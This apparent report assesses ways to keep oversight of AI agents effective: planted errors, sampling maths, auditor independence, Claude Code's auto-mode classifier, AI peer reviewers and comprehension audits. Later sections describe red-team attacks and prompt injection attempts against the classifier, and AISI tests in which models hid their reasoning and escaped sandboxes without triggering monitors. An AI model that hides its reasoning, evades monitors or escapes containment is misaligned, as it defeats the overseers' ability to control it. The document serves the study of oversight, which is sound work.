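A remedy for weak oversight helps only if it fixes the part that is failing. Better-rested analysts would have made little difference at Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings they already had. Researchers have tested few remedies for inattention or capture on people who check AI. Tests of remedies for inattention have mainly used luggage screeners, pilots and laboratory volunteers, and tests of remedies for capture have mainly used auditors.

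### Keeping reviewers alert

Airport scanners can insert the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, a practice called *threat image projection*. The software then shows the screener whether they caught the fake threat, and managers get a record of what each screener misses. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. A company would plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

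Planted items also make targets less rare. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, adding nine harmless fakes per 1,000 raises the apparent rate to about 1 in 100. For the reviewer in the earlier example, the share of flags that point to a real or planted danger rises from 1.8% to about 15%, while the workload grows by less than 1%.

The closest evidence on planted errors is the laboratory experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. Planted errors may work less well on AI output, because reviewers could learn to recognise them without getting better at finding real faults.

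A few test items also give only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors in the long run could easily score from 65% to 95% on a set of 20. A company could detect a decline across a whole team sooner than a decline in one member.

There is good evidence that breaks help people who watch a live feed. In the experiment with a 30-second interruption every five minutes, the breaks took up about a tenth of the watching time. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task, which would exercise the skills needed for checking, but they give no figures for how much either measure improves the oversight of agents.

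Making reviewers accountable has some experimental support. Bodkin and colleagues cite work from 1996 by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated aid more and showed less automation bias. But this may be because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling reviewers they are accountable might achieve less. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told participants what they would have to justify. Those who had to justify their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias.

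What people are held accountable for therefore affects how they review. A company that judges engineers by the number of changes they merge gives them a reason to check less, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets. If managers blame reviewers only for missed dangers, reviewers have a reason to refuse too much.

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. In the British breast-screening trial, when readers could see the AI's marks, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. Readers who write down a finding first have a judgment of their own to defend when the AI disagrees, though they may still abandon it.

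This requires a full unaided reading of every case, which removes much of the time AI might save. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI. The method suits a medical scan better than an agent's next command, because the user seldom has an opinion about the command in advance. It might suit plans if users first wrote down which files or accounts they expected the agent to touch.

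Managers could instead watch for signs of inattention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. A reviewer who knows that the software times reviews can leave a request open without reading it.

### Matching the work to the reviewers

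Triage by risk sends the cases that look most dangerous to human reviewers and lets the rest through. In Emre Turan's simulation, this worked better than escalating everything, but no real reviewers took part. Triage also means that nobody reviews a dangerous action if the software scores it as safe.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest two ways to make better use of reviewers' time. Software can first check whatever needs no judgment, and an agent can finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together. A batch gives the reviewer more context than separate requests, but the review comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

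A company can also limit AI output to what its reviewers can check. At the firm that told its engineers to double their productivity, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so keeping each reviewer's load constant would have meant giving up about half of the pull requests. If the limit also accounted for the growth in the median change, from 35 lines to 61, the firm would have had to merge roughly 14% fewer pull requests than in early 2025. None of the companies described so far has reported trying such a limit.

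Random sampling is cheaper, and its protection is easy to calculate:

**chance that the sample includes at least one bad item = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ**

If a random sample covers a share s of the items and k items are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With a 5% sample and 20 bad items, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With one bad item, it is only 5%.

| Share sampled | Chance of including at least one of 20 bad items | Chance of including a single catastrophic item |
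|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 5% |
| 10% | 88% | 10% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 50% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad item in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of them, the 64% falls to 46% and the 5% to 3%.

A 5% sample also contains only one of the 20 bad items on average, and the other 19 go ahead. Sampling works well when finding one bad item leads someone to look for the rest, as with an agent that keeps making the same mistake in customer records. It offers almost no protection against one command that deletes the whole database.

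### Keeping reviewers independent

Independence has the strongest field test of any remedy here. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally, rechecking their work and later adding bonuses cut false reports of compliance by more than four-fifths, at an estimated cost of $1,300 per plant. The old system already licensed and rotated auditors, so those measures were not enough by themselves.

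A company that builds AI could copy the design by assigning reviewers at random, paying its safety staff from a budget that product managers do not control, and having a second team repeat a random fifth of the reviews. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. These are reasonable extensions of the evidence, but the experiment tested factory auditors, who faced different temptations.

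Keeping reviewers independent also uses up capacity. A team that can do 720 reviews a day would cover only 600 cases if it reviewed a fifth of them twice. Reviewers assigned at random also need longer to understand a change if they do not know the software.

### Letting software approve an agent's commands

Automated review has grown faster than any of these measures. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then gets a few requests that the classifier has marked as doubtful, instead of hundreds of routine ones.

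The classifier blocked far more planted commands than 1,053 human testers did, but the test was artificial. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent did, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm grade of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

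Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. The rate was lower under auto mode at every level of severity.

This is better evidence about ordinary work than the experiment with testers, but it doesn't prove that auto mode prevented the harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode, and the systems flag all 5, but flag 80 sessions in total per 10,000 in manual mode and 208 in auto mode. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be harmful, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic would need to publish harm rates across all sessions to rule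 this out.

Anthropic also commissioned attacks on the classifier. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the ones it had missed before, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught before. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

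The attacks were unseen, so this fairly tests whether the repair generalised. The 7% applies to attacks built to defeat the classifier, so it does not estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

A third test is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without extra safeguards, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The classifier therefore had almost nothing left to stop, and the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

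Auto mode needs little computing power, and Anthropic no longer charges for it on most individual and team plans. The larger burden may fall on code reviewers. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If this extra work needs human review, auto mode leaves one person with fewer commands to approve but gives a colleague more finished code to review.

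### AI reviewers of research papers

Peer review is another test, since academic journals are also short of reviewers. Inside Higher Ed describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who run a service that pays academics to review drafts. They had a Claude model write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews of 124 papers. A model from OpenAI preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

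The result may reflect how the reviews read more than whether they were right. The political scientist Musgrave points out that the judges did not see the papers, so they could not tell whether a criticism was correct. The study also could not separate a preference for AI's style from a preference for its judgment. Musgrave had a newer Claude model review the study, and the review contained much the same objections, which is some evidence for King and Worthington's side.

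*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first of these problems. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields, nearly all from Nature's sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by the reviewer. For the best AI reviewer, 60.0% of criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

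The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. They could list at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Choosing only the strongest points may have raised the AI reviewers' score. No human had made about a quarter of their criticisms.

Papers with planted errors allow a more direct comparison of AI and human reviewers. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes tests of 15 AI models on three medical papers into which researchers had inserted errors for a 2008 study. The best model found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the 607 human reviewers in the original study. The computer scientist Nihar Shah calls the comparison slightly unfair. Nobody had asked the humans to list every fault,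 and many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to reject the paper.

AI models have quickly become better at finding errors in research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces a benchmark of errors in public policy studies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and 18 months later the best model found 99% in papers with one planted error each. Over the past year, the lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold.

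These results make it hard to defend a general claim that software cannot check difficult work. They are less informative about whether software can catch an AI agent that hides what it is doing, because a statistical error planted in a paper does not adapt to the reviewer.

### When the developer supplies the overseer

Handing review to AI often puts the company whose product needs reviewing back in charge of the review. Anthropic, for example, builds both the coding agent and the classifier that checks it. Apollo's unseen attacks gave outsiders some check on the result, but only within a pilot project that Anthropic arranged.

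King raises a similar worry about science, asking whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push papers towards the same conventional arguments and conclusions.

Government evaluators can depend on developers in the same way. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to use only OpenAI models to process the full written reasoning of OpenAI systems. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI was choosing which models its overseer could use to process that reasoning, though it may have had a good reason, such as keeping the reasoning from competitors.

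### When two models make the same mistake

A second AI reviewer adds much less protection if it misses what the first one missed. For two monitors with the same miss rate m:

**chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

Here r is the correlation between two monitors' misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. If each monitor misses 10% of violations, the pair misses 1% when r is 0, 5.5% when r is 0.5, and 10% when r is 1.

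Kim and colleagues compared pairs of reviewers of the same paper and found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between two AI reviewers and 3% between two humans. This suggests that a panel of AI models provides fewer independent opinions than its size implies, although overlap is harmless when the shared criticism is correct. The AI reviewers also shared weaknesses, such as losing track of material spread over several files. Kim and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers alongside human reviewers, not in their place.

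AISI warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots. Exame reports a simulated security test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of the older GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. It missed 51% when it could also read the older model's full reasoning.

The monitor did worse when it also saw the reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning gave a plausible excuse for each action. OpenAI does not explain the drop or say how many records the test contained. The test also included no monitor from another company for comparison, so it cannot show that the similarity between models from the same company caused the drop. In other research that Exame describes, reading the reasoning sometimes helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

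### Are AI systems becoming harder to monitor?

Automated review may also lose ground as the systems under review improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report AISI's tests of leading models before release. They conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives three of the findings:

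- **Hidden reasoning.** Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to read in such cases.
- **Controlled reasoning.** When told to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
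- **Quiet escapes.** Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The last figure covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The newest model in the study, whose developer AISI does not name, had a rate of 32%. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

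These tests show what models can do when told to, not how often they do it unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another, so the trend affects a method already in wide use. Its companion article, *Technical primer* (2026), adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

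The human testers did far worse than the classifier, which is a reason not to put humans back in charge of every approval. For routine commands, a classifier with known weaknesses is probably still safer than a tired user. There is a stronger case for keeping people involved when a mistake would do serious harm, when the AI might be hiding something, or when the only available monitor comes from the same developer as the AI.

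### Testing whether people understand what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues do not accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding unless somebody can prove it adequate. They propose *comprehension audits*, which examine the people responsible for a piece of AI research instead of the work itself. The procedure resembles an oral exam:

1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study its code, results and history without telling the team.
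2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up on work they never understood.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal.

At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work. The standard is strict for design, code and process, and looser for findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

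After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has repaired the gap. Repeated failures would suspend a unit's authority to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

Random audits are a form of sampling, so the number needed depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. With two auditors and four team members at each 90-minute meeting, the meetings for 17 audits take about 150 person-hours, and preparation would probably take much longer.

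Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, give some reason to expect failures. Developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood its concepts less well than those who did not, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not save a significant amount of time on average.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues say the grading standards are immature and propose a pilot with no binding consequences. They also acknowledge that auditors may depend on the developer for income or access, that few people have the expertise, and that competition could lead companies to weaken the rules. The audits would need access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators such access, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

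The audits would also leave some failures unaddressed. Comprehension doesn't prevent capture, for example, because a team can understand a dangerous change and still release it. Anyone who demands proof that AI review is adequate should demand the same of human review, which would fail that test, judging by the evidence from command approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose several new ideas. One is to track whether reviewers stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. Another is to check whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could reveal that the agent is adapting to weak review. They report no trials of either idea.

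### Limits that need no judgment

Some controls, such as read-only access to a database, work whether or not the overseer is attentive. An agent with a spending cap of $100 cannot spend $10,000, even if it persuades the overseer that the purchase is sensible.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting out in advance what an agent may do without approval, which saves human attention for decisions that need it. These limits also make the agent less useful. An agent without permission to change a live database cannot repair one either, so somebody has to do the repair or grant access each time.

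Some seemingly fixed limits still depend on judgment. Claude Code's classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address, but it can misjudge whether an action is one of them. Blocking the agent's connection to outside addresses would remove the need for that judgment, but it would also stop the agent from looking anything up online.

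People also loosen limits that slow them down. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions that let the agent run practically any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these permissions, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A limit lasts longer if the person it inconveniences cannot remove it alone, for example because someone on another team has to agree.
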